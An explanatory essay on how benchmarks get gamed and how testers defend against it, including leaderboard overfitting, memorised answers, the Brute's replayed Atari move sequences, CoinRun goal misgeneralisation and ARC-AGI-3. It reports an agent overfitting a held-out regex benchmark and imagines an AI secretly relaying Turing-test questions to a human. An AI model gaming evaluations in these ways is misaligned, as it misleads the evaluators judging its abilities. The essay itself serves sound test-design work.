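A tester with an item generator can use a new seed for every submission. Earlier scores carry no information about the new answers, so the majority vote falls back to 50% and the developer keeps only the best-of-N advantage. Kaggle similarly bases its final rankings on labels that it leaves out of the public scores. But good questions often take a lot of work to write, and a tester may have to reuse them many times.

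Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for this situation. It works as follows:

1. The tester keeps a record of the developer's best published score.
2. When a new submission arrives, she compares its score with the record.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, such as one percentage point, she publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the record.
4. Otherwise she shows the old record again.

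Most random sheets don't beat the record, so the developer learns almost nothing from them. With one-point steps, the record can rise only about 100 times, however many sheets he submits. A list of when each rise happened and how large it was captures the whole history. There are therefore far fewer possible histories than if he saw every score, and the union bound works again when applied to all of them.

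Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the record stays close to the true accuracy of the developer's best submission, whatever method the developer uses. The error is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm. Publishing every score allows an error that grows with the square root of k. Other proofs show that no efficient method can keep giving accurate scores for more than roughly n² submissions chosen in response to feedback, but that limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because it doesn't give a score for every submission.

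That is also its main drawback, because a developer sees the same old number whether the new version is slightly better or much worse. The protection also requires a lot of data. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a randomised version that needs a little under six times as many. The constants matter too. For 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of more than 30 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing at that size.

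In trials, the Ladder did much better than the theorem guarantees. The trials used a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. Under a majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder, the bias was no larger than the best of k random sheets would produce by luck. Rescoring 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality changed only a few places in the top ten, and those differences weren't statistically significant. The Ladder did no visible harm there, but it couldn't have helped much, because the original scores had hardly overfitted.

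A developer can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with ten accounts could force the tester to collect ten times as many questions.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different defence, which replies to every submission. The developer has a training set that he can use freely, and the tester keeps back a *holdout set* from the same source. Their algorithm, *Thresholdout*, has four steps:

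1. The tester calculates a model's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which she adds random noise, she reports the training accuracy. The developer already knew that number, so he learns only that it is roughly right.
3. If they differ by more, she reports the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, she stops answering.

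The noise gives the replies *differential privacy*, a property that computer scientists developed to protect personal records. Replacing any one item in the holdout set would only slightly change the probability of any series of replies. The developer therefore learns little about any particular item and can't fit his model to its quirks. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of models the tester can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

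As with the Ladder, the theorem is more useful for showing how the method scales than for choosing the size of a test. Suppose a tester has a budget of ten and wants 100 replies that are all within five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The formula in the proof requires about 55 million holdout items. If she drew a fresh set for each model, about 166,000 items in total would be enough. The proof's constants are probably far too cautious, but a tester who uses smaller numbers has to rely on experiments instead of the proof.

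In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment on data with nothing to learn. They gave 20,000 records random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, then split the records equally into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in the same direction on both sets and combined them by vote. With 500 attributes selected, the model scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. With Thresholdout, the analyst's estimate of the model's accuracy was valid to within the threshold of four points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good model through Thresholdout.

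The analyst in this experiment followed the ordinary practice of checking promising features against held-back data and, without trying to cheat, got the same false gain as a deliberate majority vote. Thresholdout prevented this at much lower settings than the proof requires, but it needs a suitable training set. If the training questions are much easier than the holdout questions, many honest models will exceed the threshold and use up the budget.

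### Does this happen on real leaderboards?

The theory describes the worst case, and real competitions have usually been much less affected. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Participants had repeatedly checked their progress against the labels used for the public ranking, while the final ranking used a separate set only once.

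Blum and Hardt offer a plausible explanation. If developers look only at whether a new version clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small differences, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. A majority-vote attack depends on exploiting those small differences. Developers may not always ignore them, so the Kaggle results are evidence of how people behaved in those competitions, not of how much a determined developer could gain.

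ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs sort into a thousand categories, was used as a test for much longer. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new set of test images for it. Koyejo reports in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Overfitting to the old images is a weak explanation for the fall. If it were the cause, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because they had benefited from more years of feedback, and the order should have changed. Koyejo describes the new images as harder, which would lower every model's score.

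Scores can shift together because models tend to fail on the same items. Blum and Hardt saw this when they repeatedly split the final test set of the photo competition in two. The top 50 submissions mostly rose or fell together, depending on how many hard photographs landed in each half. A change in difficulty moves all the scores but mostly cancels out in comparisons between models.

Moritz Hardt argues more broadly in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not scores. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A stable ranking helps someone choose between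 two designs, but it doesn't help a tester with a pass mark, because passing depends on the score itself.

Hardt thinks the rankings of language models are less secure because some models have had more practice on similar tasks than others. He recommends giving every model the same practice before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the strongest ones.

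Private testing can also distort a ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to vote between pairs of replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best measured score would overstate their quality by about two standard errors on average. The actual bias could be smaller, since some versions were probably better than others and testing helps a developer find them. But a rival that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage, so it can rank lower than it otherwise would.

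Companies could also learn from the votes and questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In its experiments, access to such data raised scores on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. The models had practised on the kind of question in the test. Repeated luck doesn't explain a gain that large, so dividing a tolerance by the number of tries wouldn't correct for it.

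AI agents have made it much easier to try many times. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu left an agent in a loop for a month to build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The engine ran 1.4 times as fast as a leading human-written engine on the benchmark the agent was working on. On a second benchmark, which Luu had held back, it was ten times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. Luu had told the agent from the start not to overfit. Its improvements carried over better, though only moderately, once Luu also told it that a held-back benchmark would decide the result.

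## How much would a system have to memorise to keep passing?

A developer who has a copy of the item generator can run it, work out the answers and store them in the system before the test. Suppose that a randomly drawn item has a stored answer with probability c, and that the system guesses at every other item and is right with probability g. It then passes a single item with probability p = c + (1 − c)g, and n independent items in a row with probability pⁿ.

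| Share of items stored (c) | Success rate on the rest (g) | Passes 20 items | Passes 1,000 items | Passes 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 12% | Practically never | Practically never |
| 99% | 0 | 82% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 99.9% | 0 | 98% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1/2 | 99% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.99% | 0 | 99.8% | 90% | 61% |

A system that has memorised the answers to 99.9% of the possible questions, and never guesses the rest correctly, will nearly always pass a test of twenty random questions. With 5,000 questions, it has less than a 1% chance of answering them all correctly. To have an even chance, it would need to have memorised 99.986% of the answers.

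If the test allows errors, a system may pass with far fewer memorised answers. A system that has memorised half the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average. If the pass mark is 60%, it becomes more likely to pass as the test gets longer.

### A machine with every conversation on tape

The size of a nearly complete store depends on how many different items there are. Philosophers came to this question through the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could do so by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour, then record on tape the strings in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a string that begins with it and types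 the next sentence in that string. After the judge's reply, it looks for a string that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

Block's machine would give sensible answers to anything the judge typed, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it. He considers the objection that the tape would be too long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his claim is about the concept of intelligence.

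*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) replaces conversation with addition, because it's hard to say what a book of rules for conversation would look like. A person who can't add sits in a room with a large book. Someone passes in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues through the list to reach an entry that contains the sum.

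A book listing the answer to every possible sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. It can't exist, because the universe has far fewer atoms than that: about 10¹⁰⁰ according to Levesque, though the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰. Levesque took 10²⁰ sums to be the most that engineers could build a system to store. That would cover only one in 10¹⁸⁰ of the possible sums, so a single random question would almost certainly expose the system.

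A short book can produce the same answers using a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorises it has learned to add, even without knowing that the procedure is called addition. He takes the same view of a much larger book that lists the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and explains how to combine them, because its reader is just adding in base ten billion. But if the test only ever asked for the sum of two ten-digit numbers, the reader would find each answer in one step, and Levesque would no longer call that adding. Whether a stored table is part of a general method or a complete answer key can therefore depend on the test.

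Levesque concludes that once a table is impossible, the person has to take the numbers apart and add them. This argument is persuasive when the test asks for every digit of the sum, but not when it asks for less. If the person only had to judge whether proposed totals were correct, and the false ones were always one too high, the odd-or-even trick would work on every list, even though there would be more possible items than before.

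### Can a test rule out a table?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, based a statistical argument on the size of Block's table. Shieber treats the Turing test as an *interactive proof*, a procedure from computer science in which one party puts random challenges to another until the chance that the other is bluffing becomes negligible.

He begins with a judge who draws k conversations at random from all the possible ones and finds that the machine responds sensibly in at least 75% of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a result would be at most e^(−k/16), or about one in 500 for a hundred conversations. (The tighter Chernoff bound used earlier for pass marks gives one in 480,000.) So the judge can infer that the machine can handle most conversations that she never tried.

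This inference matters because storing the answers to a hundred particular conversations takes very little space, but the size of a table covering half of *all* conversations doubles with each additional bit of text. Shieber calculates that the universe can hold at most about 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough for a table of conversations about 670 bits long. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

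Shieber (2014) shortened the limit further in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. A machine with a store as large as the universe could keep passing for about 37 seconds, but signals would take billions of years to cross the store. If the machine has to fetch its answers in time, it could keep passing for about 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, it could keep passing for less than six seconds.

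Shieber accepts that his argument does not refute Block's reply about logical possibility. His proof has a small chance of error and assumes that the machine obeys the laws of physics. That may not satisfy someone who wants to know what the word "intelligence" means, but testers only deal with machines that obey those laws.

Block had considered adding a size limit to the definition of intelligence. He objected that the limit would be ad hoc, because a different counterexample might require another amendment, and that it would concede that a machine's inner workings matter. Shieber answers that the limit isn't ad hoc, since forbidding exponential storage is a way of forbidding memorisation, and that a test can show whether a machine respects it. This seems right for tables. But Block had also described a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks"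 like those in ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks back into questions. The hybrid could also imitate someone who is bored, doesn't listen and complains about the test. It doesn't need an impossible amount of storage, so Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude it.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table must be exhaustive and not rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That rule is sensible for a thought experiment, but developers don't have to follow it.

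Shieber's bound also assumes that the judge draws conversations independently and uniformly, whereas real judges favour ordinary topics. He partly allows for this by counting one bit per character, the measured unpredictability of ordinary English, instead of the nearly five bits of random letters. But that figure is an average, like the Shannon entropy of the arithmetic generator that often produced 0, so it understates how easy it is to prepare for a judge with a favourite opening question.

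The questions must also be secret. Shieber points out that someone who only reads the transcript can't tell whether the judge kept to topics the machine had been prepared for, which he calls a "cooked demo". A pass also doesn't show where the answers came from. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other, so that both judges are talking to a person. An AI system that secretly forwarded its questions to an expert would pass in the same way, without a table of stored answers.

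### How much can a language model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can memorise in *How much do language models memorize?*. Their models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting it had to come from memory. As they added data, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached their limit, then memorised less of each example as they began to generalise.

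Other measurements give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appears a thousand times in training, and 0.7 bits with the parameters compressed to four bits each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to its own family of models, using random labels, and got about 0.8 bits. These differences matter little here because item spaces vary in size by far more than a factor of five.

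| Item space | Number of items | Bits to store every answer | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed exam with four options per question | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,600 |
| Products of two numbers of up to five digits | 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 92 billion |
| Products of two numbers of up to six digits | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹³ | 11 trillion |
| Levesque's lists of twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰¹ | 10²⁰¹ |

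The table counts only the space needed for the answers, and a model would need more to recognise each question. Even so, a fixed exam would take up a negligible part of any modern language model's capacity. Even for random five-digit multiplication, a large model could in principle store every product as a separate fact. Adding one more digit to each number makes the required storage about 120 times larger. Testers can often make the full set of answers too large for a model to store by making each question slightly longer.

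Capacity is only an upper limit on what a model memorises, so training won't necessarily create a store of answers just because it would fit. The models in Singh's experiment had room for billions of bits, yet even the best of them got most of the exposed questions wrong.

A system can also store answers outside its parameters. A one-terabyte disk holds about as much as two trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each, and a program can read it back without errors. If an agent can search files or the web during a test, the tester has to compare the size of the item space with all the data the agent can reach.

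### Why an item space can be smaller than it looks

The number of items a generator could produce tends to overstate how many answers a system must memorise. For example, if a tester always picks a seed between 1 and 1,000, there are only 1,000 possible tests, however many items other seeds could produce. A system that has memorised these tests may be able to identify all the remaining items from the first. Seeds are often 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion tests. But a developer who has the generator's code could avoid storing any answers by trying every seed until one reproduces the first few items, then running the code to get the rest.

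Templates cause a similar problem. Suppose a generator varies the name, object and numbers in "Anna has 34 apples and buys 27 more. How many does she have?", choosing from 100 names, 100 objects and 100 values for each number. It can produce 100 million questions, but the answer depends only on the two numbers. A lookup table that ignores the names and objects needs 10,000 entries, or 5,050 if it also ignores the order of the numbers. A program that adds any two numbers in the question needs no stored answers. That program would be acceptable in a test of addition, but in a test of reading word problems it would be relying on a rule specific to this generator.

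Near-copies also reduce how much a system has to memorise. Two mazes that differ only in a dead end far from the exit have the same solution, so a system that looks up the closest stored maze needs only one entry for both. Some language models seem able to do something similar, since they keep part of their advantage on a leaked question when a tester rewords it.

The generator may also produce some items much more often than others. Suppose it first chooses between "easy" and "hard" with equal probability, and there are 100 easy mazes and a trillion hard ones. A system that memorised only the 100 easy mazes would have stored a tiny fraction of the possible items, but it would cover half of the items the tester draws on average, so c in the coverage formula is 0.5.

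The tester can estimate the effective size of the question space by counting repeats. She draws m items, removes the details that don't affect the answer, and counts the pairs that match. If there are M equally likely cases, she should expect about m(m − 1)/(2M) matching pairs. Twenty matching pairs among 2,000 items would suggest that M is about 100,000, even if the generator is documented as having billions of cases. When some cases are more common than others, they repeat more often and the estimate is lower, as it should be. The method detects only the similarities she thinks to look for. A system could also use a rule to solve every item, even if none of them repeat.

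### AGITB and the learner built to pass it

*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025, revised 2026) describes a test that Šprogar managed to beat despite its large item space. The Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) has twelve tests for abilities that he thinks any generally intelligent system must have. The system receives a stream of meaningless ten-bit inputs and has to predict the next one. It has learned a sequence once it can reproduce all of it without error.

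Most of the tasks use sequences of seven inputs, a length Šprogar chose to make brute-force memorisation impractical. Each input has ten bits, which would allow 2⁷⁰ sequences, but a bit may not be on in two successive inputs. If the sequence repeats in a cycle, this rule also applies between the last input and the first. Each bit then has 29 allowed patterns, and because the ten bits vary independently, there are 29¹⁰ cyclic sequences, or about 2⁴⁹.

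At the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a model would need more than a thousand trillion parameters to memorise a table with one ten-bit prediction for each of these 420 trillion sequences. The same table would fit on about twenty large hard drives, so a space of this size limits what a model can memorise more than it limits what a data centre can store.

The nine tests that involve random inputs each run 5,000 times, and the system must succeed every time. By the coverage formula above, a system that had memorised 99.9% of the items and made no lucky guesses would pass one such test less than 1% of the time. The system must also pass all twelve tests to pass AGITB.

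A short rule can do much better than a table on part of this task. A program that always predicts the input it saw seven steps earlier will reproduce any of the 420 trillion sequences after seeing it once. This program fails other tests in AGITB, such as one that requires the system to learn a pulse every seventh step and then a pulse every eighth. Šprogar relies on combining tests because specialised systems can pass many of them individually.

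Three of the tests have no random inputs and run only once. The most important of these is the test of generalisation. The system learns several sequences in which a pattern appears, moves one place to the right at each step, and then stops. It then sees a new pattern and must predict the same pattern one place further to the right. Šprogar designed the sequences so that statistics about individual bits wouldn't give the full answer. But the rule and the final pattern are always the same, so this test's item space contains only one item, however many sequences AGITB can generate for its other tests.

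Šprogar tried to break his own testbed with a learner built from generic parts:

- a neural network that trained as the inputs arrived
- statistics on which bits tended to follow which
- a switch that fell back on those statistics when an input contradicted the network's prediction
- a built-in preference for explaining a change as the shortest possible shift of the whole input

He tuned its settings against the failures he saw during development, and it passed all twelve tests. No part of it explicitly referred to a test. A small network of the same general kind, without these additions, had failed the generalisation test. After a long random history, that network could lose the ability to learn even two-step sequences.

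Šprogar says the learner isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense. Someone could reply that it has some of the abilities the random tests measure, since it learned thousands of sequences it had never seen. That reply is weaker for the generalisation test, because the learner was supposed to discover from its inputs that patterns shift, but its designer had already built in a preference for shifts. Another test, which checks that a system starts without knowledge, can't detect this preference because it compares fresh copies of the system with each other, and every copy has the same preference.

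Making the item space larger wouldn't have helped. With twenty bits per input instead of ten, there would be about 2⁹⁷ cyclic sequences, too many for any data centre to store a prediction for each, but the preference for shifts would work just as well as before. A large item space makes a table impractical because a table needs an entry for every item, but a generator-specific rule takes the same amount of storage however many items it solves.

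To catch a system with such a rule built in, the tester has to vary the rule itself. If each trial drew its rule at random from a thousand unrelated ones, a system with a single built-in rule would pass about one trial in a thousand. A designer who could read the list might still build in all thousand, so the tester would have to keep some of them secret. Šprogar decided against secrecy and extra randomisation because he wanted AGITB to stay simple and open, and he doubts that these measures would make it foolproof. He regards a pass as meaningful only for a system whose developers didn't know the tests, and he knows of no such system that has passed.

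## Does random change in a game expose a memorised sequence of moves?

If a game always starts the same way and always responds to the same moves in the same way, a player can score well by repeating one memorised sequence of moves. Engineers call this *open-loop* play, because the player decides every move in advance and ignores the screen. The robot that left its maze with its camera covered was playing open-loop. In *closed-loop* play, each move depends on what the player sees.

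For several years, an AI could succeed in the best-known test of game-playing by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain that the console had no source of randomness. Its state could vary slightly after a reset, but the testing software removed that variation, so every attempt at a game began identically.

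### The Brute

Some of the same researchers had written a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It works as follows:

1. The program keeps a tree of everything it has tried. Each point in the tree is a complete history of the moves and screens since the game began.
2. After each game, it works back from the last move to the first and updates the best total score it knows how to reach from each point.
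3. In the next game it follows the best path so far, with occasional random moves that may lead to a better one.
4. It makes fewer random moves at points it has visited often, so the opening settles first and the search shifts to later parts of the game.

The second step relies on the game being deterministic. Trying a move once shows what it will always do at that point, so the Brute doesn't need to average over many tries. Its records include the screens, but the moves already determine those, so in effect it is searching for one good sequence of moves.

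Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two agents that learn to react to the screen. The first, DQN, is a neural network that had matched human players in many Atari games by 2015. The second, Sarsa(λ), is a simpler method that used hand-designed features of the image. Each played five games for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of continuous play, and its score in each game was the average of its last 100 attempts.

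Without noise, the Brute beat both learners at Asterix and scored about twice as much as either at Space Invaders. It did worse than both in the other three games. At Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored 1.1 points, while the learners scored about 32. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

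### Sticky actions

The researchers then repeated the experiment with *sticky actions*, where at every frame the game has a 0.25 probability of carrying out the previous move instead of the new one.

| Game | Brute: no noise | Brute: sticky | Sarsa(λ): no noise | Sarsa(λ): sticky | DQN: no noise | DQN: sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
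| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score in four of the five games when random change was added. In the fifth, Freeway, its original score was too low for the comparison to be of much use. Sarsa(λ) lost between 1% and 19% across the five games. DQN's scores fell slightly in three games and rose slightly in two, but no change was larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

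All three programs also trained with the noise on, so the table shows that the Brute can't learn a noisy game, but not what noise does to a sequence it has already memorised. The Brute can't learn because almost every attempt soon leads to a history it has never seen. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing the effect of noise on memorised play. Networks that had relied on memorisation in deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild kinds of noise, while networks trained with some noise held up better.

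### How fast a fixed sequence goes wrong

Suppose a sequence has T moves, one per frame, and each differs from the one before. Each move happens on time with probability 0.75, so all T moves happen on time with probability 0.75ᵀ. That is 5.6% for ten moves, 0.3% for twenty and less than one in a million for 49.

Repeating a move has no effect if the player was going to make the same move anyway, so T should count only changes of move. The Brute chose a move every five frames, or up to 3,600 times in a five-minute game. If half of those choices were changes, the chance of a perfect replay would be about one in 10²²⁵. Sticky actions don't affect a player that holds "right" throughout the game, because it never changes its move.

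A memorised sequence may not need to be replayed perfectly, because a late move still works in many games. A change of move arrives k frames late with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second. The Brute held each move for five frames, so a move would be lost only if the previous move was repeated for all five, which happens about once in a thousand changes.

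The program sends each move on schedule, so these delays don't push back the rest of the sequence, but they do cause errors that build up in the game. If the program alternates between walking right and standing still, each walk comes out slightly too long or too short. The errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of switches between moves. The standard deviation of one delay is two-thirds of a frame. The character's position is therefore typically off by six or seven frames of walking after 100 switches, and by about 28 frames, or nearly half a second, after 1,800. A player who watches the screen can correct each error as it appears.

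### Other kinds of noise

Machado and colleagues compared sticky actions with five alternatives that other researchers had used or that arise naturally in some games.

| Method | Effect on a fixed sequence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a random number of frames before starting | Defeats only the simplest sequences | No effect in some games, including Freeway |
| Start from a random point in a human's game | A store with one sequence per start still works | Scores from different starts aren't comparable |
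| Replace some moves with random ones | Disrupts it throughout | One wrong move can ruin skilled play |
| Hold each move for a random number of frames | Disrupts its timing throughout | The player can't react until the move ends |
| Let play run on while the player is deciding | Disrupts it if delays vary | Results depend on the hardware |

The first two leave the player in full control, but they only add starting positions to prepare for. A wait of 0 to 30 frames creates only 31 different games, and the Brute could search each one separately.

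### Does noise penalise skilled players too?

When noise is added to a game, a skilled player who presses the right button at the right time will sometimes get the wrong move. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid, and a single wrong hop can send it over the edge and lose the player a life. Noise also prevents tricks that need perfect timing, some of which exploit bugs in the games. A tester might not mind losing those, but finding them takes some skill.

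Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions with this objection in mind. A player who sees that the character is still moving can send a new instruction before it reaches the edge of the pyramid, and the old move will probably stop in time. With a fixed random delay, the player would have to wait. Their results also suggest that sticky actions usually reduce performance very little. They ran DQN and Sarsa(λ) on 60 games with sticky actions, and performance was lower than in published results in only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. In Breakout and Pong the player has to get a paddle under or behind a fast ball, so sticky actions plausibly do make those games harder.

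Noise could still change which of two skilled agents scores higher. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made sticky actions the default in *Dopamine*, a software package for this kind of research. They compared four agents under the new default settings and under the settings each agent's inventors had published. The order looked the same in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, an agent called C51 led by a large margin under the published settings, but another, IQN, led under the new ones. Sticky actions may not have caused the reversal, because several other settings also changed, including when a training game ends.

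The objection is strongest when the tester uses the noisy score to measure skill. She can instead run each system with and without noise and compare its scores. The Brute's score at Asterix fell by 96% with noise, which is hard to mistake for the ordinary effect of a few late moves.

### New levels and the moved coin

Sticky actions leave the game's layout unchanged, so an agent can react to the screen at every step and still have learned only what to do in front of each particular wall and pit. Testers began to generate levels at random to detect this.

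In 2018, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they have not seen before. It is a platform game with generated levels, and the player earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some of the gap remained at 16,000. Procgen, a collection of sixteen generated games that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2019, gave similar results. In some of its games, the gap closed only after about 10,000 training levels.

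An agent that does equally well on new levels hasn't just memorised the old ones, but it may have learned something other than what the tester intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels with the coin at the end, then moved it to random places. The agents still jumped over pits and dodged enemies competently, but they generally ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin.

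The original generator randomised almost everything except the position of the coin relative to the end of the level. An agent that simply ran to the right therefore earned the same reward as one that went for the coin, on every level the generator could produce. Running to the right is a rule that depends on how this generator builds levels, and a tester can easily leave such a rule in place while randomising everything she has thought of.

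Changing the missing feature occasionally is enough to expose the habit, but it takes more levels. Suppose an agent passes every ordinary level and misses half of the coins that the tester moves. If she moves every coin, the agent has a 50% chance of passing each level and a less than 5% chance of passing five in a row. If she moves one coin in ten, its chance of passing each level rises to 95%, and she needs 59 levels to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few per cent of the *training* levels also made agents much less likely to ignore it.

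These agents were small networks that learned each game from scratch. Their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the lessons about test design remain more useful.

### Hidden games in ARC-AGI-3

Today's AI systems already know a great deal before they start a game, and testers increasingly rely on games that the systems' developers have never seen. The most prominent example is ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded. Each game has several levels and takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

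The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so a stored sequence of moves would work as well as it did on Atari. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a program, released by the ARC Prize Foundation, that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. To protect against this, the foundation keeps another 110 games hidden, using 55 to test companies' models and 55 for a prize competition. Its official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games. According to ARC Prize, one competition entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

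Several other rules make fixed strategies and blind search less useful:

- *Random play.* The designers wanted a random player to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They are more lenient about the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In one game a random player has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of solving it, but first levels also count least towards the score.
- *Similar games.* If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the designers treat the games as too alike. This makes a rule that works across many of the games harder to find.
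- *Number of moves.* The score for a level is the square of the human move count divided by the system's. A system that takes 100 moves where a typical successful player took ten earns 1%.
- *A cut-off.* Official runs stop at five times the human move count, where the score would be only 4%. The Brute made about ten million moves in each Atari game, so its method would have no time to work.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier preview contest with more lenient rules. The contest used three hidden games and allowed up to 96,000 steps in each. It ranked entrants by levels completed and counted moves only to break ties.

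### The dispute over adapted setups

When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.5%. Much of the argument since then has been about the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness controls, among other things, what the model can remember, which tools it has, and whether it sees an image, a grid of symbols or a summary of what changed. People can also write game strategies into a harness, and then the score partly measures their skill instead of the model's.

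The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the original three, so the example seems to show that gains carry over unevenly rather than not at all.

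OpenAI objected that the official harness was also distorting the results. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human solutions to those games may have been available in training, but that would apply equally to both runs, so it doesn't explain the difference.

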